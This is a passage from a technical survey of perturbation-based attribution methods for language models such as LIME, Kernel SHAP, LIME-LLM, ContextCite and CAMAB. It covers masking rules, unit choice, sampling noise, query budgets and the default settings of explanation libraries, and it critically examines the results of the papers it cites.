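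Filling gaps helped LIME somewhat more, as expected, because LIME removes so much text. The researchers removed the highest-scoring words from the data, retrained the classifier and measured how far its accuracy fell. Removing the words chosen by LIME with BERT's replacements lowered accuracy slightly but consistently more than removing those chosen by ordinary LIME. The replacements did not improve LIME's agreement with the words that people had marked as important. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling gaps with BERT and saw no measurable benefit over an empty string.

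Stronger language models write better replacements, but they also make changes they weren't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which rate the responses of other models. They asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a response, such as its sentiment, but it nearly always corrected typos as well.

Suppose correcting a text's typos raises its rating by 0.5 and switching its sentiment from negative to positive raises it by 1. If the positive rewrite also corrects the typos, comparing it with the original gives an apparent sentiment effect of 1.5. Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the text a second time, back to negative. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so their ratings differ by 1, the effect of sentiment alone.

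This correction works on average over many texts, if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the rating. It estimates the effect of an attribute across a dataset, not of a word in one prompt. But the side effects it corrects can occur whenever a language model fills in a mask.

### LIME-LLM

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to limit these side effects by generating a single text for each mask. Words marked 1 must stay unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the slots marked 0. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once.

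Each explanation uses 20 rewrites, half meant to keep the classifier's predicted label and half meant to push it towards a different one. For example, "The soup was not good." might become "The soup was not tasty." for the first kind and "The soup was very good." for the second. For the second kind, the instructions favour masking words that seem important and forbid replacing them with synonyms. The method then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, and weights each rewrite by how many words it shares with the original and how similar its meaning is.

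The researchers tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared it with LIME, the SHAP library's partition method, LLiMe and integrated gradients, which needs full access to the model.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, computed against words marked as the reasons for the correct label. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores give 0.5.

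| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34%, 87% and 135%. These percentages are inflated because LIME did no better than chance on one dataset and far worse on the other two. A score of 0.255 means that LIME systematically ranked the marked words below the others, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM. The paper's explanation, that deletion destroys the signal, doesn't account for this, because text that carried no information would produce scores near 0.5. LIME-LLM's gains over partition SHAP are 29%, 20% and 10%. On another measure, which emphasizes precision more, partition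 SHAP did better than LIME-LLM on the film reviews (0.455 against 0.425).

It is also unclear how independent the marked words are. The main text describes them as human annotations, but according to an appendix, an earlier Claude model selected the words for SST-2 and CoLA and two people verified them.

More importantly, scores that agree with human judgement may not be faithful to the classifier. Claude has learned which words usually make a review negative, and its rewrites are meant to change the label by replacing such words. The scores could therefore match human judgement partly because of what Claude has learned, even if the classifier relies on something else. Using only correctly classified texts makes this hard to detect, because a classifier is more likely to rely on different evidence than a person would when it misclassifies a text.

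The choice of rewriting model also affects the results. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the value for SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578. With Gemini 3 Flash, the value for SST-2 was 0.682, but the value for CoLA fell to 0.544, the same as for partition SHAP. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters made the rewriting model refuse.

LIME-LLM is fairly fast for a method of this kind, because one call to Claude produces all 20 rewrites. It generated the 150 explanations in 58 minutes, while LLiMe took 11 hours.

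For most users who want to know what a model responds to, deletion is the sensible starting point because anyone can see exactly what changed. When deletion leaves fragments, rewriting is worth adding, and the rewrites should appear alongside the scores. If a word scores highly under both rules, broken text is less likely to explain its score.

### From subwords to sentences

Larger units reduce the problem of broken text, since deleting a whole sentence usually leaves a readable prompt. They also need fewer queries, but they give a less detailed explanation.

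**Subword tokens** are the smallest practical units and the most awkward. Deleting "usty" from the Krusty Krab question gives "Is this the Kr Krab?", which contains the non-word "Kr". The tokenizer may also split the altered text differently, so a user who can only send text can't be sure that the remaining tokens stay the same.

**Words** are easier to interpret, but deleting them often breaks the grammar or, as with "not", reverses the meaning.

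**Phrases** keep closely related words together. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, to find phrases of at most 10 tokens.

**Sentences** suit long documents, but one sentence can contain opposing evidence. For example, "The soup was not good, but the staff were lovely" may score close to zero because the strong effects of its two halves cancel out.

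One can also mix unit sizes by scoring sentences first and splitting only the important ones, which saves queries. In the study of 88 practitioners by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 56% preferred mixed explanations and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Repeated words and fixed text

When a word or phrase occurs more than once, the user must decide whether each occurrence is a separate unit. If a message mentions "gift cards" three times, deleting one mention may not change the model's output because two remain. Removing all three together shows their joint effect.

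But the same word can have different effects in different places. Removing both occurrences of "not" from "The soup was not good, but the service was not bad" gives "The soup was good, but the service was bad." The review is mixed either way, so a single score for "not" could be close to zero even if each negation matters. Here it is better to treat each occurrence as a separate unit, and someone interested in their joint effect can test it with an additional mask.

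The markers that separate messages in a chat should not be units. Software adds them before the model receives the conversation, to show who is speaking and where each message ends. If an attribution tool treats them as ordinary tokens, it will remove them from some perturbed prompts, and the model may then continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers would then get large scores that don't help explain how the content affected the output.

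The same applies to instructions such as "Answer positive or negative", unless the goal is to measure the instruction's effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users exclude template text such as "Context: ", and on question-answering tasks they score the passage but not the question. Hase and colleagues likewise always keep the question or claim that accompanies a document.

Fixed text also changes the "empty" prompt in Kernel SHAP. That prompt now contains the markers and the instruction but no review, so the scores divide up only the effect of the review.

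### Why the levels don't add up

One might expect the scores of the words in a phrase to add up to the score of the phrase. This is generally true only if the units don't interact. Take the refund case again, where the message needs "arrived broken", "receipt attached" and "bought last week". Now suppose that each of the seven words is necessary, and use the words as units instead of the phrases:

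| Method | Each phrase as a unit | Each word as a unit | Sum for "arrived broken" | Sum for "bought last week" |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 3/64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1/3 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |

All three phrases have the same score when phrases are the units, but adding up word scores makes "bought last week" appear 50% more important than "arrived broken", only because it has one more word. The Kernel SHAP scores add up to 1 in both cases, but the choice of units changes each phrase's share. Removing whole phrases is therefore a better way to score phrases than adding up scores for their words.

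### FeatureSHAP: larger units for code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to code. Its method, FeatureSHAP, builds on TokenSHAP but uses larger units, called features. When a model writes code from a description, GPT-4.1-mini splits the description into requirements and other meaningful pieces. When a model summarises code, a parser splits the code into the function's declaration and its top-level statements.

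FeatureSHAP deletes units and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It uses CodeBLEU, which accounts for syntax and data flow, to compare code, and BERTScore to compare summaries.

The choice of units isn't entirely stable. Over ten runs on the same description, GPT-4.1-mini produced its most common split 86% of the time on average. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that a different split can change the scores.

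To test fidelity, they inserted an irrelevant passage into each prompt and kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give this passage a share of the total score close to zero. The passage was either a nonsensical sentence or a piece of another prompt from the same dataset. The table gives the range of average shares across two tasks and four models, three from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and GPT-4.1-nano:

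| Method | Nonsensical sentence | Piece of another prompt |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.049 | 0.009–0.035 |
| TokenSHAP, summed over the passage | 0.041–0.102 | 0.049–0.123 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to assign scores | not tested | 0.014–0.031 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.194 | 0.146–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP did better than TokenSHAP throughout, but the test is easy for it. Deleting the inserted passage restores the original prompt, and the researchers had kept only cases where both prompts gave the same output. With deterministic decoding, the passage's leave-one-out score must therefore be zero. The researchers also turned off the sampling of additional combinations, so FeatureSHAP appears to have relied mainly on such single deletions. TokenSHAP's scores for words in the passage need not be zero, because deleting one word creates a new prompt. The test also can't show whether the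 relevant units have the right scores. GPT-5-mini did about as well without testing the model.

The savings are more convincing. For code generation, FeatureSHAP used about 7 perturbed prompts per explanation and TokenSHAP about 142. With GPT-4.1-nano, this reduced the time from about 51 to 15 seconds and the cost from about $0.015 to $0.002. For summaries, the cost fell from about $0.005 to less than $0.0002.

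Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, whom they describe as practitioners, though only seven worked in industry. Eighteen were doctoral students and eight were master's students, and all 37 came from the researchers' academic network. The participants rated six explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

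The participants saw no explanations from other methods, so the ratings don't show that larger units are better than tokens. They also couldn't observe what the model relied on, so their faithfulness ratings reflect their own expectations. One participant warned that a developer might accept code that handles the highlighted requirements well and overlook the others.

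## How many perturbed prompts are needed?

Attribution scores can be wrong because of sampling noise or misfit, and using more perturbed prompts reduces only the noise. Sampling noise arises because LIME and Kernel SHAP usually fit the surrogate to a random sample of masks, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. Misfit occurs when the model's inputs interact, since a linear surrogate can't reproduce those interactions.

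Suppose a refund message has 20 units, three of which are the phrases that the refund rule requires. We draw each mask by tossing a coin for every unit and give all masks equal weight. As the number of masks grows, each refund phrase's score approaches 0.25 and the other 17 scores approach 0. A score is typically off from its final value by about 0.025 with 400 masks, 0.013 with 1,600, and 0.006 with 6,400. More masks do not correct the surrogate's prediction for the full message, which approaches 0.5 instead of 1, as in the three-phrase version.

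The two errors are linked. With coin-toss masks, and many more masks than units, the standard deviation of a score is roughly

2s / √n

where n is the number of masks and s is the typical size of the surrogate's errors, 0.25 in the refund case. If the model were exactly linear and always gave the same output, s would be zero, and a fairly small set of masks would give the exact scores. Noise is therefore worst for prompts that a linear surrogate describes badly.

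### The minimum number of masks

A surrogate for m units has m + 1 unknowns, which are one score for each unit and the constant. Each mask supplies one equation, so the fit needs at least m + 1 masks whose equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others.

Suppose a prompt has four units and we use the masks 1111, 1100, 0011 and 0000. The first two units are always kept or removed together, so we can estimate only their combined score. If that score is 1, individual scores of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) fit the results equally well.

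Kernel SHAP also needs at least m + 1 prompts to determine its m scores. The empty and full prompts fix the constant and the sum of the scores, which leaves m − 1 unknowns that require m − 1 more independent masks.

For a prompt of 100 words, 25 queries give at most 25 equations for 101 unknowns, so one could choose 76 of them freely and still match every result. Software may still return 100 scores because a penalty on the coefficients selects one of the many solutions. In the four-unit example, ridge regression gives the first two units equal scores. The lasso penalty is the same for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the result depends on the software's search procedure. In both cases, the fitting method, not the language model, determines how the score is split between the two units.

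Using just m + 1 masks is also risky because the surrogate then matches every result exactly, so the fit looks perfect no matter how non-linear the model is. With 25 masks for the 20-unit refund message, the noise would be about as large as the refund phrases' scores.

It is safer to test the surrogate on masks that were not used to fit it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by predicting the effects of new random masks and checking whether the predictions rank the masks correctly. As the budget increases, the error on new masks falls and then levels off, at 0.25 in the refund case. The remaining error is misfit, plus any randomness in the model's answers.

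### Measuring the noise

The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved this rate for a modified version of Kernel SHAP. For the original version, they found empirically that the variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed constant, which is consistent with the same rate. When they explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times, nearly all of Kernel SHAP's error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias.

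To measure the noise, one repeats the explanation with new seeds, the numbers that start a random generator. Covert and Lee suggest making several small runs and scaling the result to the full budget. Say we explain a 20-word prompt ten times with 200 masks each, and the score of "not" has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the runs. A single fit to all 2,000 masks should then have a standard deviation of about

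0.20 × √(200 / 2,000) = 0.063

This figure is itself approximate, since a standard deviation from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter.

Covert and Lee also propose to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation of any score is a small fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If "not" has the noisiest score and the gap is 1.5, the fraction is 4.2%. Reaching their example threshold of 1% would take about 36,000 masks, while 5% would take about 1,400. For most questions about a prompt, 5% is probably enough.

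A report of the scores should give the budget, the number of runs, each unit's mean score and standard deviation, and ideally how often each unit ranked among the top few. If two words score 0.42 and 0.38, each with an uncertainty of 0.06, their order may well be due to chance.

When the model samples its answers at random, each run with a new seed should query the model again instead of reusing cached responses. Sending prompts with the same masks again shows how much of the variation comes from the model alone.

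A score with low noise can still be wrong. Leave-one-out uses no random masks, so when the model's output is deterministic, it gives the same scores every time, including the misleading zeros in the flag case.

### Choosing better masks

The simplest improvement is paired sampling. For each mask the software draws, it also uses the complement, which keeps exactly the units that the first mask removes. Covert and Lee found that, to reach the same accuracy on four datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 12.7, 7.4, 13.7 and 2.5 times as many samples without pairing as with it, or about nine times as many on average.

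We can see why with a refund rule that requires two phrases. With pairs, Kernel SHAP's scores depend only on the difference between the two target scores in each pair:

| Refund phrases the mask keeps | Target score | Target score of complement | Difference |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The rule isn't linear, but the difference is, because it rises by 1 for each phrase kept. A linear surrogate can therefore match the difference exactly, and the scores are exact once there are enough independent pairs. The same is true of any target score in which at most two units interact at a time. Interactions among three or more units still cause noise.

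Covert and Lee could prove the benefit of pairing only for their modified version of Kernel SHAP, and only under a condition on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also helps the original version when the sample is large.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how often masks of each size are drawn. Kernel SHAP usually draws masks in proportion to their weight in the regression, so for the 12-word restaurant sentence, 36% of the draws would keep or remove just one word. Musco and Witter instead drew masks in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how much each mask's equation can influence the regression. They proved that a mask's score depends only on how many masks have the same size. Sampling by leverage makes every size equally likely, so only 18% of the draws keep or remove just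 one word. The regression then reweights the results so that it still estimates Shapley values.

Leverage SHAP also uses pairs and avoids drawing the same mask twice. It guarantees a fixed accuracy with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of units. Accuracy here means how well the surrogate fits compared with the best possible surrogate. The resulting bound on the error in the scores grows with the misfit, and in experiments the error itself also grew with it.

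On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. On the dataset with the largest errors, using ten model evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP's typical error was about 12% of the overall size of the scores, compared with 15% for the library's version and 34% for a basic version without pairing. Pairing therefore accounted for much of the improvement over the basic version.

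Both studies used models trained on tabular data, not language models. Musco and Witter chose decision trees because software can compute their exact Shapley values. Long prompts may contain more complicated interactions, so the gains may differ in size for language models. Pairing is still worth using because it requires no extra computation.

### gSMILE's test on language models

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested four different numbers of perturbed prompts on three older language models. gSMILE is a variant of LIME whose target score is the distance in meaning between the response to a perturbed prompt and the original response. It gives more weight to perturbed prompts that are close in meaning to the original.

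The table shows the surrogate's weighted mean squared error (lower is better) and its weighted R², the share of the variation in the target score that the surrogate accounts for.

| Perturbed prompts | GPT-3.5: error | GPT-3.5: R² | Llama 3.1 70B: error | Llama 3.1 70B: R² | Claude 2.1: error | Claude 2.1: R² |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 32 | 0.039 | 0.71 | 0.037 | 0.71 | 0.037 | 0.72 |
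| 64 | 0.062 | 0.34 | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.24 | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.012 | 0.43 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.019 | 0.27 |

For GPT-3.5 and Llama, the error was lowest with 256 prompts. For Claude, the error was lowest with 128 prompts and then doubled. R² was highest with 32 prompts on all three models and much lower with any larger number. Dehghani and colleagues suggest 64 to 128 prompts as a compromise.

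These results are weak evidence for any particular number of perturbed prompts. The prompt appears to be "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and so only 64 possible masks. A sample of 128 or 256 must repeat some of them. R² also tends to be too high in small samples, because it is calculated on the same prompts used to fit the scores. Fitting six scores to pure noise would give an average R² of about 0.19 with 32 prompts and 0.02 with 256.

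That explains only part of the drop, since a version of R² that corrects for sample size also fell, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5. More strangely, the error and R² both fell, which implies that the target scores varied much less in the larger samples, by a factor of more than six for GPT-3.5. Extra masks for the same prompt shouldn't cause this, so the runs may have differed in more than their budgets. The paper also reports only one value for each budget, with no measure of the variation between repeated runs.

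Dehghani and colleagues measured that variation separately by explaining the same question ten times, with 64 perturbed prompts each time. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. These figures combine noise from the choice of masks with randomness in the responses. The significance of a standard deviation of 0.066 depends on the range of the scores, so Covert and Lee's stopping rule divides the standard deviation by that range.

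### The cost for a 100-word prompt

Suppose a prompt has 100 words, or about 130 tokens, and each word is a unit. Masks remove half of the words on average, so a perturbed prompt has about 65 tokens. The table compares a one-token label with a 200-token answer. The assumed time per call is 0.03 seconds for the label, roughly what Delaunay measured on a local 8-billion-parameter model, and 2.6 seconds for the answer, LIME's time per call on GPT-3.5 in Dehghani and colleagues' timings.

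| Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens: label | Output tokens: long answer | Time: label | Time: long answer |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 25 | 1,625 | 25 | 5,000 | 1 second | 1 minute |
| 500 | 32,500 | 500 | 100,000 | 15 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 5,000 | 325,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Sending calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Instructions repeated in every prompt add input tokens to every call, and ten repeat runs multiply the total by ten.

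With 101 unknowns, 25 calls are too few to determine the scores. A budget of 500 gives about five masks per unknown, and 5,000 gives about fifty and reduces the noise to roughly a third of its level at 500. Making 5,000 calls is practical when a local model returns a label, but usually too expensive when a paid service returns long answers. Even so, LIME by default uses thousands of samples whatever the length of the input, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out.

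Researchers have found several ways to manage with fewer queries, and each depends on an assumption about the model or the prompt.

### Few units matter

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates which sentences of a supplied text led to a response. It draws random masks that keep or remove each sentence with equal probability, measures the probability of the original response under each mask, converts this to log-odds and fits the surrogate with Lasso. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences, about a third of the usual minimum of 99.

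Results from 32 perturbed prompts cannot determine 98 arbitrary scores, but they can be enough if only a few sentences have any effect. In the example, two sentences about Antarctica's weather accounted for most of the response. There are only 4,753 ways to choose two sentences out of 98, and 32 results contain more than enough information to identify one pair.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Even in long texts, few sentences were relevant to a given statement. When there were few perturbed prompts, Lasso also predicted the results of new masks better than ordinary least squares did. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same approach to tokens and justifies it by the same assumption.

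The assumption that only a few parts of the prompt matter is less plausible for a judgement that draws on the whole text, such as whether a letter sounds polite. Lasso may then give zero to many words that each have a small effect. A zero from ContextCite means that Lasso left the sentence out of the fitted model, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect of zero.

### Learning where to look

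In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use the results from earlier masks to choose each new one. Bandit methods are named after slot machines. A gambler with a limited number of plays must divide them between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested.

Their method, CAMAB, starts with a probability distribution over all possible scores, centred on zero. It then repeats four steps:

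1. Draw one plausible set of scores from the distribution.
2. Keep every sentence whose drawn score is positive and remove the rest.
3. Measure the average log probability of the original response's tokens.
4. Update the distribution.

Sentences that seem to support the response appear in more and more of the prompts, while uncertain ones still appear occasionally. The update assumes that the sentences' effects add up, apart from random noise. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with text alone.

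Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with Kernel SHAP on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They removed the three highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability of Llama-3.1-8B's response fell, where a larger drop is better.

| Queries | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
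| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB had a large lead at 20 queries, but Kernel SHAP was slightly ahead at 100. Much of the early difference probably arose because 20 queries were too few to determine a unique score for each sentence. Kernel SHAP's prompts kept about 17 sentences on average, which suggests that each text had roughly 34. CAMAB's starting distribution compensates for the missing data by pulling untested scores towards zero.

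ContextCite did worse than CAMAB at 20, 40 and 60 queries in a related test of how much the response's meaning changed. Pan and colleagues think Lasso needs more samples to select the right sentences.

According to the CAMAB paper, the method can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too soon, and broader sampling may give better scores when queries are cheap. Because each mask depends on earlier results, the rule for scaling noise from small runs doesn't apply. Measuring the noise requires repeating the whole procedure at its full budget.

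### Removing only a few units at a time

Monteiro Paes and colleagues include two methods in MExGen whose cost grows in proportion to the number of units.

C-LIME uses ten perturbed prompts per unit and removes at most three units at once (two in one test). It groups prompts by the number of units removed, including zero, and gives each group the same total weight in the fit, instead of using LIME's distance-based weights. Removing so few units limits broken text, but it assumes that small removals reveal everything of interest. If a message contains four phrases that would each trigger a flag on its own, removing three never changes the result, and all four score zero.

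L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley value. To score a unit, it removes that unit alone and together with up to two others, all within two places of it. Neighbouring units share many of these prompts, so L-SHAP needs about nine different prompts per unit. It assumes that units interact only with their neighbours. If a patient's note mentions one warning sign in the first paragraph and a redundant one in the last, L-SHAP never removes both together, so each may score close to zero.

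Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested both methods by removing the highest-scoring parts of a text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Partition SHAP could use as many queries as whichever of the two methods used more.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
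|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME was best or joint best in four of the five rows. Its advantage over leave-one-out was only 2% to 4% in three of them, although it used about ten times as many queries. With Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that returned only text, the advantage was 12% to 16%.

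The test also suits C-LIME, because both remove only a small part of the text. The test doesn't show which method would best predict the effect of removing half the text.

### Scoring sentences before words

For summarization, MExGen scores whole sentences and then splits at most three high-scoring ones into phrases. For question answering, it splits only the highest-scoring sentence into words.

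At ten perturbed prompts per unit, C-LIME needs 50 to score the sentences of a 100-word prompt made up of five 20-word sentences. Splitting one sentence into words leaves 24 units (four sentences and 20 words), which need another 240 perturbed prompts. The total is 290, compared with 1,000 for scoring every word.

This approach assumes that an important word lies in a sentence with a high score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tested a similar assumption for leave-one-out on HotpotQA. The score of a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so discarding low-scoring paragraphs should rarely lose an important sentence. But there can still be exceptions. If the effects of a sentence's two halves cancel out, as in the review of the soup and the staff, the method would never score the words in it.

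### Using a cheaper model

*RoPE-LIME* needs only one call to the closed model, because a smaller open model processes the perturbed prompts. The experiments used Qwen-8B in place of GPT-4o-mini for these prompts. The method assumes that both models depend on the same parts of the prompt, but this can't be verified from the scores alone.

Liu and colleagues provide some support for using a small model as a stand-in. They gave the response of a 70-billion-parameter model to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from closely related releases, and the small models' leave-one-out scores were highly correlated with the large model's. Using the small models to discard half of the passages kept about 90% of the important ones, and the large model could then score the passages that remained. But a stand-in from another company may have learned to use prompts differently. One inexpensive check is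 to send a few of the perturbed prompts to the closed model as well and see whether its answers change where the stand-in predicts a large effect.

RoPE-LIME also has its own sampling rule, called Sparse-K. It sets the number of perturbed prompts to

N = c × log K

where c and K depend on the number of units. The paper describes this growth as logarithmic, but in all five of the best settings c was equal to the number of units or half of it. With natural logarithms, the best setting for texts of 9 to 11 sentences gives about 18 prompts for 10 units and 300 for 100 units. That is well below ten prompts per unit, but it grows faster than the number of units.

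The rule did better than leave-one-out at finding the sentences people had marked as supporting facts. For texts of 9 to 11 sentences, a randomly chosen marked sentence scored higher than an unmarked one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for leave-one-out, the chance level. The researchers picked the best settings on the same examples they used for this comparison, so the advantage is probably somewhat inflated.

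Another comparison tested RoPE-LIME against gSMILE on 50 short questions, with 60 perturbed prompts for each method and no Sparse-K sampling. On the same measure, using words people had labelled as influential, RoPE-LIME reached 56% and gSMILE 43%. RoPE-LIME used probabilities, while gSMILE compared generated texts, so the gain may come from the better target score rather than the stand-in model.

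## What do the default settings of the software do?

The default settings of LIME and Kernel SHAP software determine most of the choices described so far. The table compares the defaults of five explainers from four packages. These defaults come from uithub's copy of the lime source code, SHAP's documentation of its KernelExplainer, Captum's source code, and the *LIME* documentation page of Interpreto, a library that explains Hugging Face models. In the table, m is the number of units.

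| Setting | lime | SHAP KernelExplainer | Captum LIME | Captum Kernel SHAP | Interpreto LIME |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Sampling budget | 5,000 | 2m + 2,048 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Weighting kernel | Exponential, on cosine distance × 100 | Shapley | Exponential, on cosine distance | Shapley | Based on cosine distance |
| Kernel width | 25 | None | 1 | None | Computed by a function |
| Penalty | Ridge, strength 1 | Lasso, for selection only | Lasso, strength 0.01 | None | No parameter for it |
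| Units with a nonzero score | At most 10 | At most 10 | Those that Lasso keeps | No limit | No limit |
| Unit | Distinct word | Column of a table | Each number in the input | Each number in the input | Word |
| Removal rule | Deletion | Value from background data | Replacement with 0 | Replacement with 0 | No parameter for it |

Captum's in-code documentation gives the default budget as 50 for both methods, but the code uses 25. Fifty is the default for the more general class that Captum's LIME is built on.

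If each word of a 100-word prompt is a unit, at least 101 perturbed prompts are needed to determine the scores. By default, lime uses 5,000 and KernelExplainer uses 2,248, which are enough. Interpreto uses only 100 and Captum only 25.

KernelExplainer has no default unit or removal rule for text, because it takes a table of numbers as input. To use it on a 100-word prompt, a user can represent the words as a row of 100 ones and supply a row of 100 zeros as the background data. The user then writes a function that applies a removal rule to turn any row of ones and zeros into a perturbed prompt. Using ten background rows instead of one would multiply the number of model calls by ten.

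The packages also differ in which score they explain. The lime package expects a probability for each class, while Interpreto explains logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word can change a logit substantially without affecting the answer. SHAP explains whatever number the user's function returns, unless the user selects an option that converts probabilities to log-odds.

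By default, lime explains the second class in the list, whatever the model predicted. If the function returns the probabilities in the order positive, negative, neutral, lime explains "Negative" for the restaurant sentence, even though the model answered "Neutral". Setting `top_labels` to 1 makes lime explain the predicted class instead.

### What lime's width of 25 means

The lime package multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before it applies the kernel, and it takes the square root of the usual exponential:

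weight = √exp(−(100 × D)² / 25²)

If a mask removes 50 of 100 words, D = 1 − √0.5 = 0.293. The scaled distance is 29.3, the exponential is 0.25 and the weight, which is the square root of the exponential, is 0.50. The formula in the section on LIME has no square root, so the same kernel has a width of about 0.35 there.

The width of 25 therefore only makes sense with the scaling. A custom version of LIME that applied a width of 25 to the unscaled distance would give the half-deleted prompt a weight of 0.9999, and all masks would count almost equally.

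Captum uses a width of 1 on the unscaled distance. ELI5, another explanation library, by default applies no exponential and uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight. The three defaults treat the same masks quite differently:

| Words removed from 100 | lime | ELI5 | Captum LIME |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

ELI5's documentation warns that ELI5 users can get opposite explanations by choosing neighbourhoods of different sizes.

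The figures for Captum assume that every word contributes equally to the input. Captum calculates the distance between the original and perturbed inputs, whereas lime calculates it between masks. If the input consists of token numbers, Captum's weights depend on the arbitrary numbers the tokenizer assigns. Suppose three tokens have the numbers 300, 400 and 50,000. Replacing the first with 0 leaves the weight at 1.00, but replacing the third lowers it to 0.61. Zero may also be the number of a real token, and Captum then inserts that token instead of leaving a gap.

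The packages also draw different masks. Captum's LIME keeps each word with a probability of one half, so about 95% of its masks remove between 40 and 60 of the 100 words, and its samples almost certainly don't include the original prompt. The lime package always includes the original prompt, and its perturbed prompts keep about 70% of the words on average after weighting.

### Lime's units

Lime's default bag of words gives the restaurant sentence 11 units. Because lime returns at most 10 scores, one of them gets none.

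The code reveals some further details that matter for language models:

- Capital letters count, so "The" and "the" are separate units.
- Words end at any character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. "Wasn't" becomes "wasn" and "t", and all contractions ending in "n't" share the unit "t". In "The soup wasn't hot and the staff didn't smile", deleting that unit leaves "wasn'" and "didn'".
- Spaces and punctuation always stay. Deleting "not" from "The soup was not good." leaves two spaces in a row.

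Informal English often expresses negation with contractions, so the second rule can split a negation's score between two fragments. One of those fragments also carries part of the effect of all the other contractions in the text.

Setting the option `bow` to false gives each occurrence of a word its own score, but it also makes lime replace removed words with "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. A half-masked 100-word prompt would then contain "UNKWORDZ" about 50 times, which may well affect the language model's output. Scoring each occurrence by deletion also requires setting the placeholder, `mask_string`, to an empty string.

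### Ten words out of a hundred

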